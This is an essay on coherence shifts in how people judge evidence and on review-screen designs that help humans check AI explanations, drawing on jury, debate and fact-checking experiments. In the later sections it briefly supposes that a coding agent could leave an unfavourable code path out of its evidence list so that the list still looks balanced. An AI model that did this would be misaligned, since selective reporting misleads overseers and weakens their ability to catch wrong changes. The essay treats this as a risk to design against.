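To separate these possibilities, researchers would need participants to rate the individual facts, as they did in the legal experiments. The experiments described here recorded only participants' decisions, confidence and opinions of the explanations. Marusich and colleagues could easily have collected such ratings because their task included a table of facts. For example, they could have asked participants, both before and after showing the explanation, how much a student's absences mattered.

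## What reduces coherence shifts in people who judge evidence

Psychologists have tested remedies for biased judgment mainly in mock trials, negotiations and quizzes. A remedy might reduce how much people re-rate the evidence, change their verdicts, or only lower their confidence. Only the first of these reduces the coherence shift, and few researchers have measured that effect. A changed verdict isn't necessarily better, and Zenker (2018) counts a technique as successful only if the new decision also meets a standard such as the law.

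### Asking people to be fair

Telling people to be objective is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't seem to work. Engel and Glöckner describe an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student. Although the researchers told everyone to be fair and objective, participants still favored their assigned side, showed coherence shifts and came to want that side to win.

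Simon and Read list many studies in which people kept reasoning in a biased way after researchers had pointed out the bias, explained the harm it does or urged them to avoid it. Neither feedback nor payments of up to €100 for accuracy removed the bias. People rarely notice that their view of the evidence has changed, so they see nothing to correct. Many of the biased participants were already reasoning carefully. Simon and Read don't expect harder thinking to help, and predict that it will usually make coherence stronger.

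### Considering the opposite

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two instructions for reducing bias in how people judge evidence. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Earlier work had found that people rate the study they agree with as better conducted and come away with more extreme views. Telling some participants to be as unbiased as possible made no difference. The researchers told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This instruction, known as "consider the opposite", removed the bias from their ratings. The participants already had firm opinions, so the result may not apply to coherence shifts, which can start without one.

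Simon later applied the idea to legal cases. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) argues that legal doctrine on four aspects of the trial rests on misconceptions about how people think, and that better procedures could reduce errors. Carbone reports that Simon asked participants, late in the task but before their final decision, to consider that the other side was right. Their coherence shifts were about half as large as without this instruction. Simon cautioned that the shifts were not always large to begin with, which made a reduction hard to detect.

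Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) used similar instructions in two other experiments. In the first, people answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and some of them wrote down reasons for and against each answer before choosing. Those who did so had confidence that better matched their accuracy. In the second, writing a reason against the chosen answer also helped, but writing only a reason for it did not. The questions came with no evidence to re-rate, so these experiments showed a benefit to confidence and did not measure coherence shifts.

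Spamann (2024) describes negotiation experiments in which researchers randomly assigned students to one side of a lawsuit. After half an hour of preparation, the students tended to overestimate the strength of their case, and many negotiations failed as a result. In 1997, Babcock and colleagues asked participants to write down the weaknesses of their own case first, which eliminated both problems. Spamann doesn't mention any effect on ratings of individual facts.

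### What the network predicts

In the network model of the coherence shift, considering the opposite adds input to the conclusion that a person is moving away from. The payments example shows why timing and strength should matter. The agent's explanation adds 0.1 to "approve", and each of the four facts has an outside input of 0.1. Suppose the engineer seriously considers that the fix is wrong, which adds input to "reject". Alternatively, the engineer might look for flaws in all four facts, which could halve each fact's outside input. The network then settles as follows:

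| What the engineer does | Favorable facts | Contrary facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| **Considers the opposite from the start (input 0.1)** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Considers it after settling on approval (input 0.1)** | 0.73 | −0.33 |
| **Considers it after settling, twice as seriously (input 0.2)** | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| **Looks for flaws in every fact from the start** | 0.69 | −0.54 |

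Considering the opposite from the start completely cancels the explanation's influence. Once the engineer has settled on approval, the same effort has almost no effect, and only an input above about 0.17 restores the contrary facts. Finding flaws in everything slightly increases the shift, moving the facts an average of 0.61 from their isolated values instead of 0.55, because the verdict has more influence over weaker facts.

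The exact numbers mean little, but the model suggests that an objection should target the person's conclusion rather than the evidence in general. The successful instructions mostly did that.

### Finding flaws in every piece of evidence

Carbone's first study, which gave jurors different mixes of evidence in a murder case, also tested the more general kind of instruction. After each of the six pieces of evidence, some jurors had to imagine being the opposing attorney and write down its flaws, any other explanation for it, and anything in it that might help the opposing attorney's side. Carbone expected this "devil's advocate" task to work better than Simon's instruction because it began earlier and covered each piece of evidence.

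It did not reduce the shift. On a scale from −7 (strongly implies innocence) to 7 (strongly implies guilt), these were the average final ratings of the six items:

| | Listed flaws | Did not list flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **Voted guilty** | 2.05 | 1.72 |
| **Voted not guilty** | −1.71 | −1.17 |
| **Gap** | 3.76 | 2.89 |

The gap was wider among those who listed flaws, as the network model predicts, although the difference could be due to chance (p = .09). A rough margin of error runs from a narrowing of about 0.1 points to a widening of about 1.9. Halving the shift would have meant narrowing the gap by about one point, so this result is good evidence that listing flaws did not have the effect Simon reported.

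The task did not reliably change the jurors' confidence or the overall share of guilty verdicts, but it may have made verdicts depend less on the order of the evidence. Among jurors with no special instructions, 52% voted guilty when the prosecution's evidence came last and 27% when the defense's did. Carbone found no such difference in the groups that received instructions, but did not test whether those groups differed reliably from the group without them.

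Asking for objections can also backfire if people struggle to think of them. In a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people asked to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves less assertive than people asked to recall six. They apparently took the difficulty of finding twelve as evidence that they weren't very assertive. Similarly, a juror asked for ten objections who can think of only three might conclude that the case is strong. Carbone's data show no sign of this. Jurors listed 7.4 flaws on average, and the final ratings of those who listed seven or more did not differ reliably from the other jurors' ratings.

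### Justifying the verdict

Some of Carbone's jurors expected to justify their verdict in writing to the lawyers and in person to the researcher. This had no detectable effect on the ratings, the verdicts or confidence. Carbone had predicted that it would strengthen the shift, since people want to appear certain and consistent, while others might expect accountability to make jurors more careful. The result was similar in the libel experiments, where students preparing to explain the case to someone else showed about the same shift as those judging it.

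Accountability has mixed effects elsewhere too. Carbone cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, who found that accountability sometimes reduces reliance on rules of thumb, sometimes makes people more sensitive to irrelevant details and sometimes has no effect.

Jury deliberation also requires people to defend their views. Carbone reports Simon's finding that it doesn't reduce coherence shifts and can make them worse, because jurors who argue for a position become more attached to it. Simon (2012) concludes in *More Problems with Criminal Trials* that other safeguards, including cross-examination, jury instructions and appeals, improve accuracy to a limited extent but can be ineffective or harmful under realistic conditions. For example, a lawyer who tries and fails to discredit a witness can make the testimony seem more reliable.

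### Hearing the other side's story

Carbone's third study, of 276 mock jurors, tested whether the defense's story works better if it comes early. Everyone first read the prosecution's account of the murder. Half then read the defense's account before seeing the individual pieces of evidence. The others read and rated the evidence first, then read the defense's account. All of them gave a verdict and final ratings.

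Carbone concludes that hearing the defense immediately reduced coherence effects marginally among jurors who acquitted (p = .09). But the acquitting jurors who heard the defense immediately rated the evidence −1.66 on average, compared with −1.19 for those who heard it later. Their ratings were further toward acquittal, which is the opposite of what a smaller coherence shift would produce. The study also had no isolated ratings, so it could not measure a shift from a neutral starting point. The evidence fit together slightly less closely for the jurors who heard the defense immediately, as Carbone predicted, but that difference was even less certain.

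The timing of the defense made no difference to the ratings of jurors who convicted (1.46 and 1.45). It did not reliably change verdicts either, as 38% voted guilty after the early defense and 36% after the late one. Confidence was also about the same. With this many comparisons, one result at p = .09 could easily be due to chance.

People may benefit more from producing an alternative themselves. Carbone describes an experiment by Hirt and Markman in which people explained how one sports team might beat another, and then became more likely to predict that result. If they also had to explain a different outcome, the bias disappeared. People became less biased even when both explanations had the same team winning, first by a landslide and then narrowly. Participants only made predictions and didn't rate the underlying facts.

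In another experiment that Carbone describes, people were told that risk-taking firefighters do the job best, and later that this was untrue. Many still believed it because the reasons they had thought of still seemed good. The correction worked when they also had to think of reasons why cautious firefighters might be better. The network model likewise predicts that a conclusion can persist after the information that led to it is withdrawn, unless something supports the alternative.

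Just reading both sides protects people much less. Simon and Read note that balanced evidence fails to moderate people's existing attitudes and can even make them more extreme.

### Rating the evidence first

Having people rate each fact before they reach a view is not enough by itself to prevent coherence shifts. The jurors in Carbone's first study and the students in the libel experiments had already rated similar evidence in isolation, and their ratings still shifted.

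These participants could not see their earlier ratings, and most would have remembered them badly. Carbone's jurors who voted guilty had rated the six items at an average of 0.47 in isolation, but they remembered ratings that averaged 1.66, close to their final average of 1.85. A visible record of the earlier ratings might help people notice the change, but none of these experiments tested one. Another remedy, judging a case step by step, kept mock jurors' conclusions close to their own ratings of the evidence but gave the last fact extra influence.

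### Training and experience

Carbone's second study found no shift in public defenders, but with nine participants it is too small to show that expertise prevents one. It also tested no remedy. Eight of the participants thought the defendant was not guilty. Their average rating of the evidence was −1.83 in isolation, −1.63 midway and −2.10 at the end, so they rated it as favoring the defense even before they read the case. Their confidence averaged only 49 on a scale from 0 to 100.

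Other evidence suggests that experience alone gives little protection. Simon's 2012 article cites research in which judges did little better than lay people on many fact-finding tasks. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied experienced debaters at international competitions that randomly assigned them a side. The debaters came to believe factual claims that favored their side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times as large.

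Training that makes people practice seeing both sides may help more. Frenkel and Stark (2015), in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment*, discuss a study of more than 2,000 California lawsuits in which one side had rejected a settlement offer. The researchers counted a rejection as an error if that side then did no better at trial. Lawyers' years of experience made no appreciable difference to the error rate. In personal injury cases, plaintiffs made this error 53.2% of the time overall but 45.2% when their lawyer was also a trained mediator. For defendants, the rates were 26.3% and 16.8%. These lawyers had chosen to become mediators, so they may already have been more open-minded. Their clients also made the final decision on whether to settle.

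*Have you considered the opposite?* reports an experiment in which 100 sworn police officers received either a consider-the-opposite instruction or no further guidance. The researchers measured the alternative hypotheses the officers came up with and describe the effect as promising. Alternative hypotheses could improve an investigation, but an officer can write one down and still see the evidence against the original suspect as just as strong.

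### How much these studies can settle

Of the remedies covered here, only Simon's instruction has been reported to reduce the coherence shift itself, and one result from the researcher who developed the theory is not enough to establish that it works. Carbone's null result doesn't refute it, because the two instructions differed in several ways. Simon asked people late in the task to doubt their conclusion, while Carbone asked them from the beginning to find flaws in every item. To learn which difference matters, researchers would have to use the same case and separately vary what people are asked to question and when they are asked.

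An experiment comparing one remedy with no remedy would also need more people than most of these studies had. Judging by the variation in Carbone's first study, it would need about 475 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the shift, and about 1,900 for the same chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter.

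## Review screens that keep the evidence separate from the explanation

Simon's instruction to consider the opposite is the only remedy reported to reduce the coherence shift in mock jurors. Companies that use AI have options that courts lack, because software controls what an overseer sees and when. A review screen can hold back the AI's answer, list the evidence separately, or require a judgment before the next page opens. Researchers have tested several such designs, measuring what people decided, how long they took and how sure they felt. They did not measure how strong each fact looked to people, so we can only infer that any of these designs would reduce the shift.

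### Judging before the AI's answer appears

In the network model, an explanation has the most influence on people who are still undecided. An engineer who has already reached a view on the payments bug should resist it better, which is why reviewers should judge the evidence before they see the explanation. But the model also predicts that an engineer who has settled on rejection will hardly respond to a good explanation.

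Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they began in medicine and aviation, for example as checklists or as a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied them to AI explanations in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These were the results for finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong:

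| | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 49% | – |
| **Explanation shown immediately** | 8% | 64% |
| **Explanation after a forcing step** | 27% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. The effects of the three steps did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than simply waiting.

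Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing step and 56% without one. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing steps lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People also found designs with forcing steps more complex. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the forcing steps.

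Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) had 70 people judge whether short news items were true or fake, then see an AI's prediction and judge again. When a bare prediction contradicted a correct first answer, people switched to the AI's wrong answer about 45% of the time. This shows that people often aren't settled on an answer they have recorded, but because everyone judged first, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without that step.

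Judging first may also change the direction of a coherence shift without reducing it. The students in the libel experiments showed large shifts toward conclusions they had reached themselves. An engineer who rejects the fix too early may come to see the passing tests as worthless. That is still an improvement in one way, because the engineer's mistakes will be less likely to match the agent's.

### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

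A more drastic change is to remove the AI's recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" design, in which a system gives an answer and then justifies it. An evaluative system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. For instance, the tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) shows users an image of a skin lesion with the evidence for and against different diagnoses.

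If a small push toward one verdict starts the coherence shift, this design should remove that push. But people can still form a leaning of their own, which was enough to produce a shift in the legal experiments.

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested the idea on 375 people in Germany. Participants estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. One group could click to see the AI's evidence for and against a high income. This group had the worst average error score, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no AI and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The differences could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that access to the evidence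 helped.

Part of the problem was that only 63% of people opened the evidence in every round. When describing how they decided, people with no AI mentioned 3.1 of the characteristics on average, while those with the evidence buttons mentioned 1.6. The AI's list seems to have partly replaced their own reading of the facts. People with the buttons also took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people working alone.

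Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues that had better results. Participants classified house prices, and seeing evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions without taking more time. The task had only six characteristics, and some of the evidence was on screen from the start, so people had less to look for.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect on the decision criterion instead. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Here, the criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs before saying that the theme is there, rather than before accepting the AI's answer. The AI was right 70% of the time:

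| | Change in criterion compared with no AI | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation alone** | −0.19 | Yes |
| **Recommendation and explanation** | −0.34 | Yes |
| **Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives** | −0.21 | Yes |
| **Evidence without a recommendation** | −0.09 | No |

Accuracy and discriminability did not differ reliably between the groups. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no more stable.

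Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower people's standards of evidence and that evidence alone does not. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because evidence alone and a bare recommendation differ by only 0.10, and each figure has a standard error of 0.06. Evidence alone differs much more clearly from a recommendation with an explanation, by 0.25, so adding an explanation seems to have lowered people's standards further. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when working from evidence alone, about two-thirds longer than with a bare recommendation.

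Neither experiment deals with how the evidence is selected. If the coding agent compiles the list of facts for and against its own fix, it can leave out the second code path, and the list will still look balanced.

### A case for the other answer

An overseer could instead see two explanations, each supporting a different answer. The second explanation should interrupt the shift by supporting the rival conclusion before the overseer settles on the first. In the network, giving "reject" equal support from the start completely canceled the explanation's influence.

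Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2018, in which two AI systems debate and a person or a weaker AI judges who is right. They expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie. The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its five experiments had 507 participants and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, for example about American policy on supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group dealt with a single AI advocate for one of the statements.

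Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically reliable gain, but barely changed with a single advocate, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports showing a rival case, though the effect may be smaller than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, so the debate group started unusually low, and some of its gain may be a return toward that level. The groups were also small (92 people for the debate and 80 for the single advocate, inferred from the percentages), so the difference of about nine points in their final accuracy could be due to chance.

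After the debates, people's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judges with those who went on to discuss the question in groups, 61.3% of the judgments after the debate were correct. Among judgments made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75.0% were correct. When several people's independent votes were combined, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Group discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterward. Two reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before discussing them.

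Earlier debate experiments, which Carro and colleagues also review, had mixed results. Debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could read a source text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters lacked that advantage, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question without one. Code review is closer to the first situation, because an agent can read far more of the program than an engineer has time to read.

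However, a rival explanation has to be good, because a weak one can backfire, just as a weak defense story can be worse for a defendant than none. Strong rival explanations can also cause problems, because a model told to argue against every change will argue against the sound ones too.

### Explanations in pieces, and notes about their limits

A finished explanation presents all its claims at once, already connected. If it appeared piece by piece, readers might judge each claim before the whole account could influence them. Yao tested this by coloring the words that had pushed the AI toward "true" or "fake". Some people saw all the words colored at once, while others clicked to reveal the 24 most influential, three at a time. A fourth version added a warning that the AI might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events.

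| What people saw after judging | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Average rise in confidence (0–100 scale) | Median time before the final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction alone** | 32.1% | 5.1 | 2.6 seconds |
| **All the words at once** | 32.9% | 8.1 | 4.0 seconds |
| **Three words at a time** | 22.1% | 10.3 | 7.8 seconds |
| **Three at a time, with a warning** | 27.1% | 4.6 | 8.8 seconds |

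Part of gradual reveal's apparent advantage is accidental. People in that condition had more often chosen the AI's wrong answer before they saw it, so fewer of them could switch to it. Among those who had first chosen a different answer, about 36% switched with gradual reveal and 46% when all the words appeared at once. Yao could not rule out statistically that the two formats were equally good. Gradual reveal also raised confidence the most, although final accuracy was slightly lower than initial accuracy.

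It was also a poor test of whether revealing an explanation gradually can interrupt a coherence shift, because it showed people the AI's prediction first and the most influential words afterward. Each click gave them more support for a conclusion they had already seen. A better design would ask people to judge each claim before showing them the conclusion. Holding back part of an explanation isn't enough either. *AI Watchdog* cites work in which partial AI solutions reduced people's reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further.

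The warning may have made people too cautious. When the AI was right, 87.6% of people who saw the warning ended up agreeing with the AI, compared with 94.3% of those who saw the same gradual explanation without the warning. This difference is also uncertain.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people handle AI errors and finds that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" have weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. For the payments bug, "this agent often misses code that charges cards outside the checkout program" would be much more useful than "check the agent's work", and would also include a fact that the explanation left out.

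*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 non-experts decided whether to grant prisoners parole, sometimes while seeing a display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the display, their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias than when they worked alone, but only marginally less than when they had AI advice without the display. The researchers generated the displayed bias at random and kept the AI's recommendations balanced. The experiment therefore shows that such a display can change decisions, but not that people can use an accurate one to find bad recommendations.

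### Explanations that are cheap to check

All the designs so far try to protect the reader from the explanation. An explanation could instead help the reader find errors. In the network, a fact with stronger independent support loses less value when the verdict conflicts with it. The engineer should therefore find it harder to dismiss the fact that the second code path charges cards after confirming it in a log than after reading it in a colleague's message.

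*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance, in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. The highlighted route did not reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest (50 by 50 squares), because following the route was much easier than solving the maze.

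Overreliance also fell more when the explanation was easier to check, as a highlighted route is compared with written directions such as "left, up, right." People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they earned more for accuracy, too. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, which people change when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

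Every wrong route in these mazes went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the error. The agent's explanation of the payments bug has nothing comparable to reveal a mistake. To make it similarly easy to check, the agent would have to link each claim to a record that could contradict it, such as the payment company's log.

Reviewers seem more likely to open evidence when it is on the review screen than when it is behind an external link. *Show me the evidence* notes that people clicked on external links only 10% to 28% of the time in earlier studies. Its fact-checking experiment put two evidence documents on the review screen. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

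People opened all the documents 83% of the time when they had no explanation, but only 55% to 57% of the time when they had a written one. Yet they did not follow the AI more often. Across all conditions, they used its verdict on 73.4% of claims where it was right and 35.7% where it was wrong, with no reliable difference between types of explanation. This fits the idea that having the evidence available protects people from a persuasive explanation, but the experiment can't establish that because everyone in it had the evidence. People also judged the documents partly by whether they contained statistics, because the researchers had left out the names of the sources. A review screen should therefore show where each fact came from.

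Jingyi Sun, one of the researchers on that experiment, argues in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) that no single form of explanation suits every task, and that researchers should measure separately whether an explanation convinces people, reflects the model's reasoning and helps with the user's goal. One method in the thesis finds passages where the evidence and the claim agree or conflict, and explains how they affect the model's certainty. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw such explanations followed 32.1% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for those who saw ordinary explanations. The difference wasn't reliable, and some people found the new explanations confusing. The approach still deserves further tests because it keeps contrary evidence in the explanation.

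Reviewers who can ask the AI questions may still be unable to check its claims. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports that conversational explanations can give people an illusion of understanding, which may lead them to rely on the system too much. By contrast, Blanchard and colleagues find that cited sources and visible inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, since both make checking easier.

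### The payments bug, step by step

A review screen for the payments bug could combine several of these designs. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| | What the engineer sees | What the engineer records | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Rate the facts** | The goal (each customer pays once), the code change and the four facts, with their sources | How strongly each fact suggests that the fix works or fails | Legal experiments, which used ratings to detect the shift but did not prevent it |
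| **2. Take a position** | The same screen | A provisional decision, and what would change it | Tests with AI, with mixed results |
| **3. Read both cases** | The agent's explanation next to another model's best case that the fix fails | The claims on which the two disagree | Tests with AI on debate, and legal experiments on considering the opposite |
| **4. Check the disputed claims** | The relevant log entry or line of code for each claim | Whether the source supports the claim | Tests with AI on mazes and fact-checking |
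| **5. Rate the facts again** | The four facts and the first ratings | New ratings, with a source for every change | Neither |
| **6. Decide** | The completed record | A final decision, made before seeing a second reviewer's | Tests with AI on independent voting |

The coding agent shouldn't collect the facts for the first step, because it could leave out any that don't fit its explanation. A separate program could take the test results, error rate, support tickets and colleagues' comments directly from the systems that hold them. The program should also hide the agent's description of the change and its comments in the code, so that the engineer doesn't read the explanation before giving any ratings. These precautions are sensible, but they aren't based on either kind of experiment.

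The first ratings only record how the engineer rated the facts before seeing the explanation. They are not strictly isolated ratings, because the engineer already knows what the facts are about and may be forming a view while rating them. The record still matters because students and mock jurors misremembered their earlier ratings as closer to their final ones than they were.

Suppose the engineer uses a scale from −5 (strong evidence that the fix fails) to 5 (strong evidence that it works). The ratings, which are invented, might look like this:

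| | Before the explanation | After it | New information about this fact | Rating kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | 2 | 3 | None | 2 |
| **Error rate fell** | 2 | 1 | Sales records show fewer orders that week | 1 |
| **Customer's complaint** | −3 | −1 | The payment company's log suggests a temporary hold | −1 |
| **Second code path** | −3 | −1 | None | −3 |
| **Total** | −2 | 2 | | −1 |

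Adding up ratings is a crude way to decide, but it shows what the fifth step can catch. After reading the explanation, the engineer would favor approval. Only two of the four rating changes, including the large one to the complaint, have a source and should stand. Restoring the earlier ratings for the other two makes the total negative again. The engineer should now check the payment company's log to see whether the second path has charged any cards since the trial release.

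Asking for a reason is weaker than asking for a source, because people can easily invent a reason for a rating that has already changed. But requiring a source will sometimes block a good correction. An engineer may reread the tests and realize they are better than they first seemed, but have no new source to cite. The screen should let the engineer keep that change but mark it for the second reviewer.

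This procedure takes time, and engineers who find it tedious may give every fact the same rating or click through without reading. In Kornowicz's experiment, more than a third of participants skipped some of the evidence, even though they had only four estimates to make and could earn a bonus for accuracy. A company could require the full procedure only for changes that move money or are hard to reverse, plus a small random sample of the rest. For other changes, it could require only the list of facts and the provisional decision, which add the least work.
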